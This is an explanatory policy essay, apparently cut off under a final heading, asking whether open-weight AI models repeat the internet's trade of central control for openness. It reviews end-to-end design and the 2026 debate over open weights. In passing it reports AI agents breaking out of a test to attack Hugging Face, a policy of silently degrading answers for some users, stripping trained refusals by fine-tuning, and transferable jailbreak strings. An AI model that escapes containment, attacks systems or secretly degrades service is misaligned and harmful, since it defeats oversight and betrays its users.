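# Do open AI models repeat the internet's trade of control for openness?

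## What the internet gave up for openness, and what an open-weight model is

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Users can access a closed model only through servers run by its developer or a partner. People in AI policy disagree about how freely developers should publish the weights of powerful models, and people on several sides cite the early internet as a precedent.

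The internet's designers kept the network itself simple and left most of the work to users' own machines and programs. Anyone could therefore offer a new service without asking the network's operators, but the operators had few places from which to stop spam, fraud or break-ins. This exchange of central control for openness can be called "the bargain", though nobody negotiated it. Some people expect open-weight models to repeat its success. Others point to the harm it allowed and doubt that anyone could take back a published model. Some think that control merely passes to someone else, and others think that a model has too little in common with a network for the comparison to teach much.

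### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) is the standard statement of the reasoning behind the simple network. It considers whether a designer should put a function such as error checking inside the network or in the programs that use it. The end-to-end argument is that some functions need the knowledge of the communicating applications to work completely and correctly. The network cannot supply these functions, so the applications must. Saltzer, Reed and Clark wrote that engineers had used this reasoning for years without recognising it as a principle.

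Their example is a program that must copy a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk without damage. The program reads the file from A's disk in blocks and hands them to the communication software, which splits them into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where software unpacks the data and passes it to the other half of the program, which writes the file to B's disk. The file can be damaged at almost any step. A's disk may return wrong data, or the software at either end may copy the data incorrectly. A processor or memory chip may have a temporary fault. The network may drop, alter or duplicate a packet, and either computer may crash halfway through.

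Even if the network's builders add checks and resends until no packet ever arrives damaged, they have dealt with only one threat out of five. A careful program must still guard against the other four, and Saltzer and colleagues describe a way to do this that takes little work. The program stores a checksum with the file, a short number computed from the contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. When the copy is complete, B reads it back from its own disk, computes the checksum again and sends the result to A. If it differs from the stored checksum, the program starts again. This check catches errors from every source, including the network. The extra work inside the network reduces how often the program has to retry, but doesn't affect whether the final copy is right.

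They had seen people overlook this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a system of local networks joined by gateways (machines that pass data from one network to the next) checked every packet on each hop between gateways. Programmers assumed the network was reliable, but the checks did not cover data inside a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. An operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings.

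The end-to-end argument has exceptions, mainly for speed. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, the chance that a file of 100 packets arrives whole is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. For 1,000 packets it is about 1 in 23,000, so a program that could only resend the entire file would hardly ever finish. Some checking of individual packets is clearly worthwhile, but the argument doesn't settle whether the network or the program should do it. In live speech, holding back the sound until the network has recovered a damaged packet ruins the conversation, whereas the listener can just ask the speaker to repeat what was lost. Saltzer and colleagues therefore called the argument a guideline, not an absolute rule.

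One of their smaller examples mattered a lot in the later debate. Two people who want privacy should encrypt their messages themselves, since otherwise they have to trust the network with the keys, and the data is exposed between the network and the receiving program. But an organisation that wants to stop its own users from leaking secrets may well want the network to encrypt everything automatically, because a leaker will not do it voluntarily. The end-to-end argument deals with services that both ends want, and it offers little help with a restriction that one end wants to escape. In 2001 Blumenthal and Clark concluded in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* that a function hostile to the application generally has to sit inside the network, since nobody can expect the application to include it voluntarily.

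### A network that forwards anything

*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) gives further reasons for the simple network, and they had little to do with freedom. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, funded the work and wanted communication to survive the loss of parts of the network. The designers therefore kept the record of each conversation (which packets had gone out, which had arrived) on the two machines that were communicating, so a gateway could fail without ending the conversation. They also had to connect existing networks, including radio, satellite and telephone-line systems, so they required only that each could carry a packet of reasonable size with reasonable, imperfect reliability.

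The two main internet protocols, TCP and IP, began as one. The designers split them once they saw that some uses, such as speech, needed packets quickly more than they needed every packet. IP tried to deliver each packet but did not guarantee delivery, while TCP, running on the end machines, added ordering and resending for the programs that needed them. Clark contrasts this with networks built to the X.25 standard, which guaranteed reliable delivery and had no way to turn the guarantee off. The internet ran over them, but could not offer its full variety of services there.

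Because the network made no assumptions about what it carried, new uses required no change to it. Blumenthal and Clark count this as the most important benefit of the end-to-end arguments. Tim Berners-Lee, in W3C's *Act now to save the internet as we know it* (2017), recalled that when he invented the World Wide Web in 1989, he made it available over the internet without paying a fee or asking anyone's permission. Building and offering something new without asking the owner of the underlying system is usually called permissionless innovation. In a letter to Congress, Vint Cerf, who created TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, traced much of the internet's success to a design with "no gatekeepers over new content or services" (Davidson, *Vint Cerf speaks out on net neutrality*, Google blog, 2005).

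Both men were campaigning at the time for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and Cerf was writing for Google, which had a commercial interest in it. They were therefore not impartial about how much of the internet's success its design explains. Their narrower claim, that the Web needed nobody's approval, is hard to dispute.

The same features made it hard to stop anything from the middle of the network. A control point is a place in a system where someone can allow, block, change or observe what others do. Blumenthal and Clark noted that a control point inside a network works only if the traffic passes through it and the device there can read enough of that traffic to make a decision. Internet routers, as engineers now call gateways, choose new paths as conditions change, so no single location carries every exchange. Senders can also encrypt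 their traffic, leaving an observer with little beyond the source and destination addresses. Most messages carry a port number, a rough label for the application they are meant for, but this was an unreliable means of control. Some providers refused traffic on certain port numbers, and some developers responded by moving away from predictable ones.

The internet always allowed some control. Most users reach it over a single link, and whoever runs that link can filter or record what crosses it. Company firewalls and wiretap orders served on internet providers both rely on this. But an operator in the middle of the network had no general way to tell a harmful program from a useful one, or to trace either to a person.

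Under a strict end-to-end design, for example, the network delivers unwanted bulk email, the recipient's software accepts it, and the recipient has to delete it. Every machine must also defend itself against intruders. The original argument did not raise these problems because its examples were of cooperating machines, as in the file transfer, where both ends work to produce a good copy. Blumenthal and Clark thought that the loss of trust between users might be the most fundamental change in the internet. They wrote that the early group of users who trusted one another, on a network that did not interfere, was "gone forever", and that the end-to-end arguments supplied no "guard rails" for what replaced it.

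They did not conclude that the network should police its users, because they expected controls inside it to set off an arms race, with users encrypting or hiding their messages and authorities banning encryption or blocking whatever they could not read. They also asked readers to imagine an internet where every new application had needed a licence. Where possible, they preferred remedies at the network's endpoints or outside the technology, such as laws against unsolicited faxes or penalties for mislabelled content. They thought enforcement could take advantage of the fact that a bank or commercial website is easier to find and hold to account than an individual customer. They conceded that law mostly acts after the harm is done and stops at borders.

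### A trade that nobody knew they were making

It is easy to read back into this history a decision to sell control and buy openness. The record does not bear that out very well. Clark's paper of 1988 gives the overriding goal as connecting existing networks, and then ranks seven others in order of importance:

1. to keep working when networks or gateways fail
2. to support several types of service
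3. to accommodate a variety of networks
4. to allow distributed management
5. to be cost-effective
6. to make it easy to attach a machine
7. to account for the resources that people use

Clark attributed this order of goals to the network's military setting. In wartime, commanders care more about getting whatever resources are available than about accounting for them, and he wrote that a network meant mainly for commerce would have put accountability near the top. He used the word narrowly, to mean recording who used how much. Such records would still have helped somewhat in tracing abuse later, but the architecture had few tools for producing them.

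When Clark reissued the paper in 2013 with his own comments, he noted that the list did not include the word "security". Looking back, he found it somewhat odd that his discussion of network failures had not even hinted that someone might cause one on purpose. Security came first on the list of requirements for a future internet that he drew up around 2008. He also pointed to a contradiction in the old design. Moving functions to the end machines meant trusting those machines to behave, but without records in the network there were few ways to discipline one that did not. The designers had tolerated this because the first experiments involved a few implementations that they could control. He wrote that by 1988 they could see the problem coming but had no idea how to think about it.

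The benefits were also partly accidental. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that the original internet had become an engine of competition "unintentionally", because its framers were not economists and had wanted flexibility for developers.

The internet's designers do seem to have avoided central control on purpose. Engineers who had helped to build the internet wrote to Congress against SOPA and PIPA, two bills on online copyright, in a letter that the digital-rights group EFF hosts. They recalled that their priorities had included "minimizing central points of failure or control". They were writing decades later, during a fight over censorship, which may have coloured their memory, but their account fits the fourth goal on Clark's list. However, there is no sign that the designers weighed this goal against the damage that strangers might one day do to one another over the network.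 The idea of a bargain came from later observers describing the outcome. An AI developer deciding whether to publish a model, by contrast, can learn from the internet's history.

### Weights, and the powers a developer gives up with them

A language model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. To answer a question, a program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text a few letters at a time. The program is ordinary software, and everything achieved by the expensive training is in the weights.

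Weights are also easy to copy. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Rounding each weight to fit in half a byte, a form of quantisation, reduces that to about 35 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Getting a copy takes only a download, though running a large model quickly can take expensive hardware.

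A developer can publish a model's weights but keep back the training data and code, so an open-weight model need not be open source in the full sense. There are also options between complete secrecy and complete openness, such as releasing a model in steps or selling access to it through a programming interface. For control, the important distinction is whether anyone outside the developer gets a copy of the model.

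Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe what changes when a developer releases a model's weights. They want regulators to keep the most capable models off public download, but the mechanics they describe are plain enough that their position matters little. A developer that hosts its own model can control how people use it only because each request arrives at the developer's machines.

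| What the developer may want to do | Model on the developer's servers | Copy on someone else's machine |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Log requests and look for unusual patterns | No requests come back |
| Refuse a request | Refusals trained into the model, and filters around it | Trained refusals only, which the holder can try to remove |
| Cut off a user | Limit or close the account | There is no account |
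| Correct a fault | Change the model once, for everyone | Publish a new version, which holders may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Existing copies go on working |

Refusals and filters are both safeguards, meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Filters are separate programs on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the holder can alter them by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. A holder can also merge the model with others, connect it to tools that act on their own, and upload the result for more people to use. None of this requires the developer's consent or even its knowledge. Toh and Jain add that a safety test of the original model therefore establishes little about models derived from it, which nobody has to test before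 people use them.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control only over the copies that others download. If it also runs the model as a service, it keeps all its powers over that service, which some users prefer for its convenience. A licence can also forbid particular uses of the downloaded weights, but enforcing it requires finding out who is breaking it.

The user gains most of what the developer loses. Someone with their own copy of a model can work on confidential documents without sending them to another company, and can rely on the model to behave the same way next year. Although Toh and Jain want restrictions, they list several benefits of open weights: adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent auditing and less dependence on a handful of providers. This closely resembles the internet, where a new application needed no permission in 1989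 for much the same reason that nobody could veto spam.

### Five claims inside the comparison

People who say that open-weight models repeat the internet's trade of control for openness are usually making several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Five are specific enough to test against evidence.

1. Capability moves to the edge. The internet put applications on users' own machines, and open weights would do the same for machine intelligence. The claim is weak if open-weight models trail far behind the best closed ones, or if hardly anyone has the hardware to run the good ones.

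2. Central control points disappear. On this claim, once the weights are public nobody is left who can observe, refuse or withdraw. It fails to the extent that websites distributing models, companies renting out computing power or others along the way can still stop misuse.

3. Innovation follows. Open weights should lead people to build things that the owners of closed models would not have built or allowed. Counting downloads cannot settle this. The test is what people do with open models that they could not have done by paying for access to a closed one.

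4. Protection is costly to add later. Engineers had to fit security to the internet after the public had come to depend on it, as with HTTPS, which encrypts traffic to websites. For models, the issue is whether anyone can add a safeguard to copies already in circulation, and if not, whether protection elsewhere can make up for it.

5. Control returns elsewhere. Internet providers and large online companies acquired much of the power that the original design had withheld from the network's operators. With models, the candidates include the firms that host them, distribute them or supply the chips. If control does come back in this way, it matters a good deal who ends up holding it, because a company that can block a dangerous request can usually block an inconvenient one too.

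## The view that openness paid off online and will again

The most prominent recent case for open weights is an open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models at a time when officials were considering limits on Chinese ones. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They did not oppose closed models as such. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter on X and wrote that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

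Other people have made a similar case that draws more on history. They include Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, and Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Taken together, they argue that nobody can tell in advance what the best uses of a new technology will be. If people need permission to try things, whoever grants it will refuse many good ideas or never hear of them. A shared foundation makes it cheaper to start, so more people try. When many people can inspect that foundation, they find its faults. It is also dangerous for a few companies to control an important technology, even if they mean well.

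### What the internet's own history supports

In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski recalls how entrepreneurs could build on Cerf's protocols and Berners-Lee's Web without negotiating for permission. Cloud computing, much of the software industry and the text that companies now use to train AI models followed. Konwinski calls this an "explosion of innovation no single company could have planned". This history is good evidence for the premises about prediction and permission. Berners-Lee never had to ask a telephone company to approve the Web, and a company asked to do so in 1989 could hardly have known what it would be worth.

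Konwinski's explanation of why this happened is less well supported. He credits particular people with deciding to keep the infrastructure open, against telecom and computing companies that had strong reasons to close it. That describes Berners-Lee better than the network's designers, since Clark's list of goals suggests that the freedom to add new applications was partly a by-product. This doesn't undermine the premises, which concern what openness led to, not what anyone intended. But Konwinski wants people to choose openness deliberately, and the internet is a weaker example of that than he suggests.

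Konwinski's example of a gatekeeper in AI is Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. In 2026 it adopted a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski complained that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its own to make. The episode shows that the owner of a closed model can interfere with other people's work without telling them, but not that this happens often or that good ideas have been abandoned for lack of permission. Most developers can buy access to a closed model without explaining what they want it for. The owner can still change the terms or withdraw access, so the premise about permission applies to closed models, but less strongly than it would to a network that approved each application in advance.

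The internet also supports the premise about cost, but anyone could adopt its protocols for free, whereas training a new version of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) costs billions of dollars by Konwinski's estimate. Someone has to spend that money and then give away the result. The US military paid for the early internet through DARPA. Konwinski, who does not support openness unconditionally, proposes a research commons in which universities and companies would share large amounts of computing power, funded partly by public and philanthropic money. He admits that it could not match the budgets of the largest AI companies. The letter's signatories want the government to expand access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. DARPA's role is a better precedent for these requests than for the request to avoid restrictions.

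The internet's record on concentration is mixed. Konwinski writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar point in an August 2026 essay quoted in eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. He called it "inherently problematic" to think that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. Open protocols stopped any one company from owning the internet's foundations. But O'Reilly, writing in 2026, thinks that every wave of computing, including the internet, has begun with distributed innovation and ended with the winner gradually closing its products. If he is right, the internet's history is a good reason to fear concentration, but less of a reason to think that early openness prevents it.

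### The letter's precedent is software

The letter starts with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who disputed the common belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and share. The letter does not mention Cerf, Berners-Lee or network protocols but, as it points out, open-source software now supports most of the internet, which makes the two histories easy to conflate.

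Zuckerberg had used the same precedent in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He predicted that open models would overtake closed ones, much as the open-source operating system Linux had overtaken companies' privately developed versions of Unix. Meta has since changed course twice. It launched its flagship model, Muse Spark, as a closed product in April 2026 (NDTV, *The Great AI Rift*), then released the weights of a version of it in October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

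O'Reilly's more detailed example begins in 1995, when Netscape and Microsoft both hoped to control the Web by supplying the browser and also the server, the program that sends out web pages. They raced to build every feature into their own products. Apache, an open-source server, remained a plain web server with a clean way for outsiders to attach extensions without asking permission or waiting for the next release. Within a few years it was by far the most popular server. O'Reilly exaggerates in describing its rivals as "history" by then, because Microsoft's server kept a substantial share of the market for many years.

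O'Reilly calls this pattern, in which strangers can extend a small core through standard interfaces, the "architecture of participation". He thinks it matters more than the licence. Unix attracted collaborators even though AT&T owned it, while OpenOffice, an open-source office suite built as one large block, never gained much of a community. He therefore regards open weights as "table stakes", the minimum needed to take part. In his view, a market's openness depends on how easily people can swap one component for another. He counts the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, as progress whether or not the underlying model is open.

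O'Reilly quotes two developers whose experiences differ on how much open weights matter. Addy Osmani told him that almost nobody he works with is changing weights, but that they constantly rewrite the software around the model. Drew Breunig has started using two Chinese open models, GLM and Kimi, because they follow directions better inside software he has customised. On O'Reilly's account, then, open weights are not enough for a success like Apache's, and it is unclear how much such a success depends on them. O'Reilly is an ally of the signatories, but this conclusion is awkward for them.

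Open-source software also supports the premise about unplanned uses. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) describe how the programmer Paulus Schoutsen wrote a small script to control his home lights and posted it online. Other people extended it to more devices, and by 2024 millions had installed the resulting system, Home Assistant. Customers also benefit because they can keep their data and change suppliers. The founder of Red Hat, a company that sells support for Linux, told O'Reilly that the company really sold control. The signatories make much the same promise about open weights.

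They extend the idea of building on earlier work to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They present it as a normal technique in the tradition of improving existing technology, and say that targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. They don't say how to tell legitimate distillation from unlawful copying.

The evidence for the premise about inspection comes almost entirely from software. Ramaswamy and Perault quote the maxim "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which they credit to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, though Eric Raymond coined it and named it after Torvalds. Ramaswamy and Perault also cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 78% of enterprise users said open source improved security, but the survey measured opinion, not faults. The internet's protocols were public too, and public scrutiny did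 not prevent spam or break-ins. The premise also may not carry over to weights. People can read source code but not billions of numbers, so, as a writer for the Chinese outlet Huxiu objected in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), the signatories have shown only that outsiders can test an open model. Such testing still has some value, since a researcher with a copy can do it without the developer's consent.

### What changes if the two precedents are confused

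An open-weight model is much more like a program than a protocol. People can copy a program and alter their own copies regardless of what others do. A protocol is an agreement about how machines exchange data. It works because everyone follows the same one, and it carries whatever people send. Software is therefore the better precedent for claims about cost, adaptation and customer control, while the protocols provide stronger evidence about permission.

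The typical harms are different too. People who praise the security of open-source software mostly have in mind faults that hurt its own users, who want them found and are glad to install the fix. Spammers and fraudsters harmed strangers by using the internet much as its designers had built it. Wide inspection does little to stop them, because there may be no fault to find, and they would not install a fix anyway. Saltzer and colleagues' encryption example depends on the same difference, between people who want privacy and people leaking secrets.

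Open-source software is an encouraging precedent for the first kind of problem, such as a hospital's worry about errors in its own model. The hospital has the second kind if it worries that criminals will use an open model to break into its computers. By choosing open-source software as their precedent, the signatories leave out the internet's experience with the second kind. Konwinski relies on the internet's protocols as a precedent, so he has to accept that they brought spam as well as the Web.

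### What the signatories concede

The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Its signatories accept that the original developer cannot control released weights, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They give two main reasons why this doesn't justify a ban. First, attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Second, closed models can also fail, through a breach or misuse that outsiders cannot detect, and these failures are worse when everyone depends on a few models.

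An incident that same month gives both reasons some support. Agents run by OpenAI, a developer of closed models, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j pointed out that Hugging Face had defended itself with open models because it could not get access to frontier models that were capable enough, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. One case is not enough to tell whether defenders or attackers gain more from open weights overall, and closed developers could fix this problem by giving defenders access to their models.

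Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim about safety in a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But he thought it at least as likely that openness would make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while defence takes years. The signatories do not answer this argument, because they reason mostly from cybersecurity, where defenders can often fix a fault soon after finding it.

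Ramaswamy and Perault have another answer to the loss of control, which is for the law to punish harmful use and leave development alone. Liability would usually fall on the company that brings a product to the public. They quote Ben Brooks, then at the model developer Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. But law mostly comes too late to prevent harm, as Blumenthal and Clark conceded about their own legal remedies for the internet. That delay is tolerable for fraud, but much less so for the kind of attack that worries Amodei.

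### Who gains, and whether it matters

Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and companies such as Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, want cheaper models, as Forlini noted in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Meta earns its money from advertising, so publishing weights costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for access. The first 25 signatories were also not all independent. Huxiu pointed out that two of them, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, had led the creation of a third, the lobbying group American Innovators Network.

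The other side has interests too. Constantin observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which did not sign at first, had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Even so, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic, the only leading developer that refused to sign, publicly called for tighter controls on chip exports and large-scale distillation. AI Central noted in *Cui Bono* that both measures would help protect Anthropic's investment in closed models.

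The signatories' financial interests do not undermine most of their premises, because anyone can check the claims about unplanned uses and the cost of entry against the history of the Web or Linux. Amodei accepted several of the signatories' claims although his company competes with open models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that sells neither models nor chips, makes much the same case in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*. The signatories' interests matter more where outsiders have to rely on their judgement, as with the claim that openness may be among the best routes to AI safety. The signatories offered no measurements for that claim, and many of them would make money if governments believed it.

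## The view that openness gives up control that cannot be regained

The internet's history can also be read as a warning. Its designers left control out of the network while its users were few and mostly trusted one another. By the time strangers were abusing it, too many people depended on it for anyone to replace it.

On this view, a developer that publishes a model's weights repeats the internet's trade of control for openness, but faster, with something more dangerous, and permanently. The internet took decades to spread beyond its first users, whereas thousands of people can copy a new model within days. A capable model may also supply skills that an attacker lacks, while a network carries whatever the attacker already has. Internet providers could start filtering spam because mail still passed through their machines, but nobody has similar control over copies of a model. GitHub and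 Hugging Face can remove a model from their sites, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

People who argue this way mostly start from the properties of models and don't state the parallel with the internet. In an early example, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) thought it misleading to compare models with open-source software. They accepted that openness had done much more good than harm so far, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level needed for the most extreme harms. They worried about later models because publication has no "undo" function.

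Their best argument is that models are harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software completely, and automatic updates spread the fix. A flaw in a model is harder to locate, and the fix is often partial. Users also have less reason to install it, because a safety update often removes something the model could do, while a software update usually makes the program better for whoever installs it. A criminal has a reason to keep the old version of an image generator, and so does an artist who wants it to produce nudes.

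Seger and colleagues also described how publishing one model can weaken others. Researchers had used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, reliably made the models comply. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Three positions that are easy to confuse

On 22 July, Axios (2026) published a report headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Five days later, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models. Both descriptions are possible because being wary of open models can mean supporting any of at least three policies.

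The strictest policy is that nobody should publish the weights of a strong model, whatever the tests of it show. Toh and Jain's proposal comes closest. Toh and Jain sort models into three tiers. Models for learning would be free to download, and models for research and business would come with conditions that tighten as capability rises. Nobody could download a model in the frontier tier. Vetted organisations would use it through services that record who did what. A regulator would score each model from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four scores decides the tier:

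T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_safety)

A model of moderate ability can therefore be placed in the frontier tier if it can work for long periods without supervision. A good safety record can widen access within a tier, but it cannot move a strong model to a lower tier. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that approached American frontier performance according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), would presumably belong in the frontier tier.

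A milder policy is to allow publication unless tests show that a model is too dangerous. Seger and colleagues held roughly this view, and added that a model too risky to publish now may become safe to publish later, as society's defences improve.

In Anthropic's statement of July 2026, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed stopping American companies from using Chinese open models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He wanted mandatory pre-release tests for cyber and biological risks and for signs that a model might act against its developers' intentions. The tests would cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not the weaker ones that startups and universities typically produce.

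He worries less about open weights than about an authoritarian government building the most powerful models and using them for war or repression. He pointed out that such a government could keep its best model secret.

Amodei doesn't say in the main text of his statement what should happen to a model that fails the test. Presumably its developer could not release it until the problem was fixed. That would be harder on open models even if the test were the same, because only the developer of a closed model can count on a filter staying in place. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competitors. The exemption for weaker models addresses this concern for a university laboratory, but not for a company trying to publish a rival to Anthropic's best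 model.

The remaining policy is to release models in stages and require evidence of safety at each stage. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose making openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety". Most models could still go straight to public download. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value might go only to researchers whose identity the developer had checked, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the model's weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never qualify for public download.

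This differs from a threshold mainly in who bears the burden of proof. If a test is inconclusive, a threshold would let the developer publish, while Özcan and colleagues would make the developer wait. Inconclusive results will probably be common, because tests of dangerous capabilities are still immature.

OpenAI has come close to acting on this view. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, and deliberately fine-tuned it to do malicious tasks. It published the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. By 2026 OpenAI's position was less clear. It signed the letter against premature restrictions, but told Axios that it wanted open models to fall under a national framework, which it had not specified.

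### What irreversibility proves

Even the letter's signatories accept that developers cannot control published weights. But nobody can recall a published chemistry textbook either, and few people think that is a reason not to print one. Irreversibility makes mistakes more serious, which is a reason to check carefully before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

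There is a stronger version of the argument. A developer that withholds a model this year can publish it next year, but a developer that publishes cannot change its mind. Waiting keeps both options open. A rough sum shows when that is worth the delay. Let b be the benefit of having the model public for one more year, p the chance that it would lead to a disaster which a year's wait would allow people to prevent, L the cost of that disaster, and s the chance that attackers would get an equivalent model anyway. Waiting pays if

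(1 − s) × p × L > b

For example, with a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, waiting is worth $5 billion if nobody else would publish an equivalent model, but only $500 million if there is a 90% chance that somebody would. Concluding that a model should not be released because it cannot be recalled therefore also requires assuming that the expected harm is large and that withholding the model would prevent much of it.

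The first is plausible for some dangers but not for others. Society already copes with the nuisance of phishing emails, but even a small chance that a model would help an amateur make a pandemic virus would justify a long delay. Nobody has shown that a published model can do this. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they thought that waiting for some before acting could be a serious mistake.

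OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss bear on both premises. The larger version scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biological work, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores are some reason to worry about what open models know, though answering questions is a long way from making a weapon. But open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about as well, so an attacker could have downloaded one of those if OpenAI had not released gpt-oss.

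People who argue for a release usually estimate its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools and closed models already make possible. But each release changes what already exists. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the models available that month, and the next developer can count gpt-oss among the tools that attackers already have. Özcan and colleagues call this a moving target. A series of releases could each add very little risk and still together make a dangerous capability available to everyone.

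### Whom withholding delays

Whether withholding prevents harm also depends on who wants the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, train a copy on a closed model's outputs or use a foreign equivalent. Many defenders have no such options. If so, a restriction may delay defenders longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

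Commey makes this precise by assuming that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). On average, publishing the model would add that fraction of the model's usefulness to what the group can do at that point. The example rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, publication would add about 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders.

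Opportunists, by contrast, have little money or skill, so their rate is close to zero and publication gives them nearly the full 100%. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should publish. The rates are assumptions, and changing them can make any of the model's four policies come out best: hosted access only, early access for defenders, or immediate publication with or without default safeguards.

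The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when the danger comes from amateurs and no equivalent model is public, which matches the fear about biology fairly well. It is much weaker when the danger comes from a government's hackers. Once another developer publishes a comparable model, withholding no longer keeps the capability from anyone, so a single company's restraint only delays access until then.

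One way to use that time is to give defenders early access. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, as The Next Web describes it, vetted organisations can use the company's cyber models to find and fix security flaws without receiving the weights. In Commey's model, this gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders need six months on average and the model is published after a year, a given defender has about a 64% chance of finishing in time at Commey's rate for attackers.

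Restraint has to be collective to last. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so their tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive but would not end it. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to work, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thought this possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. Little has been set up for this so far. British and American government bodies have recognised restricting publication as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds no clear mechanism for acting on that.

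### Whether restriction drives use out of sight

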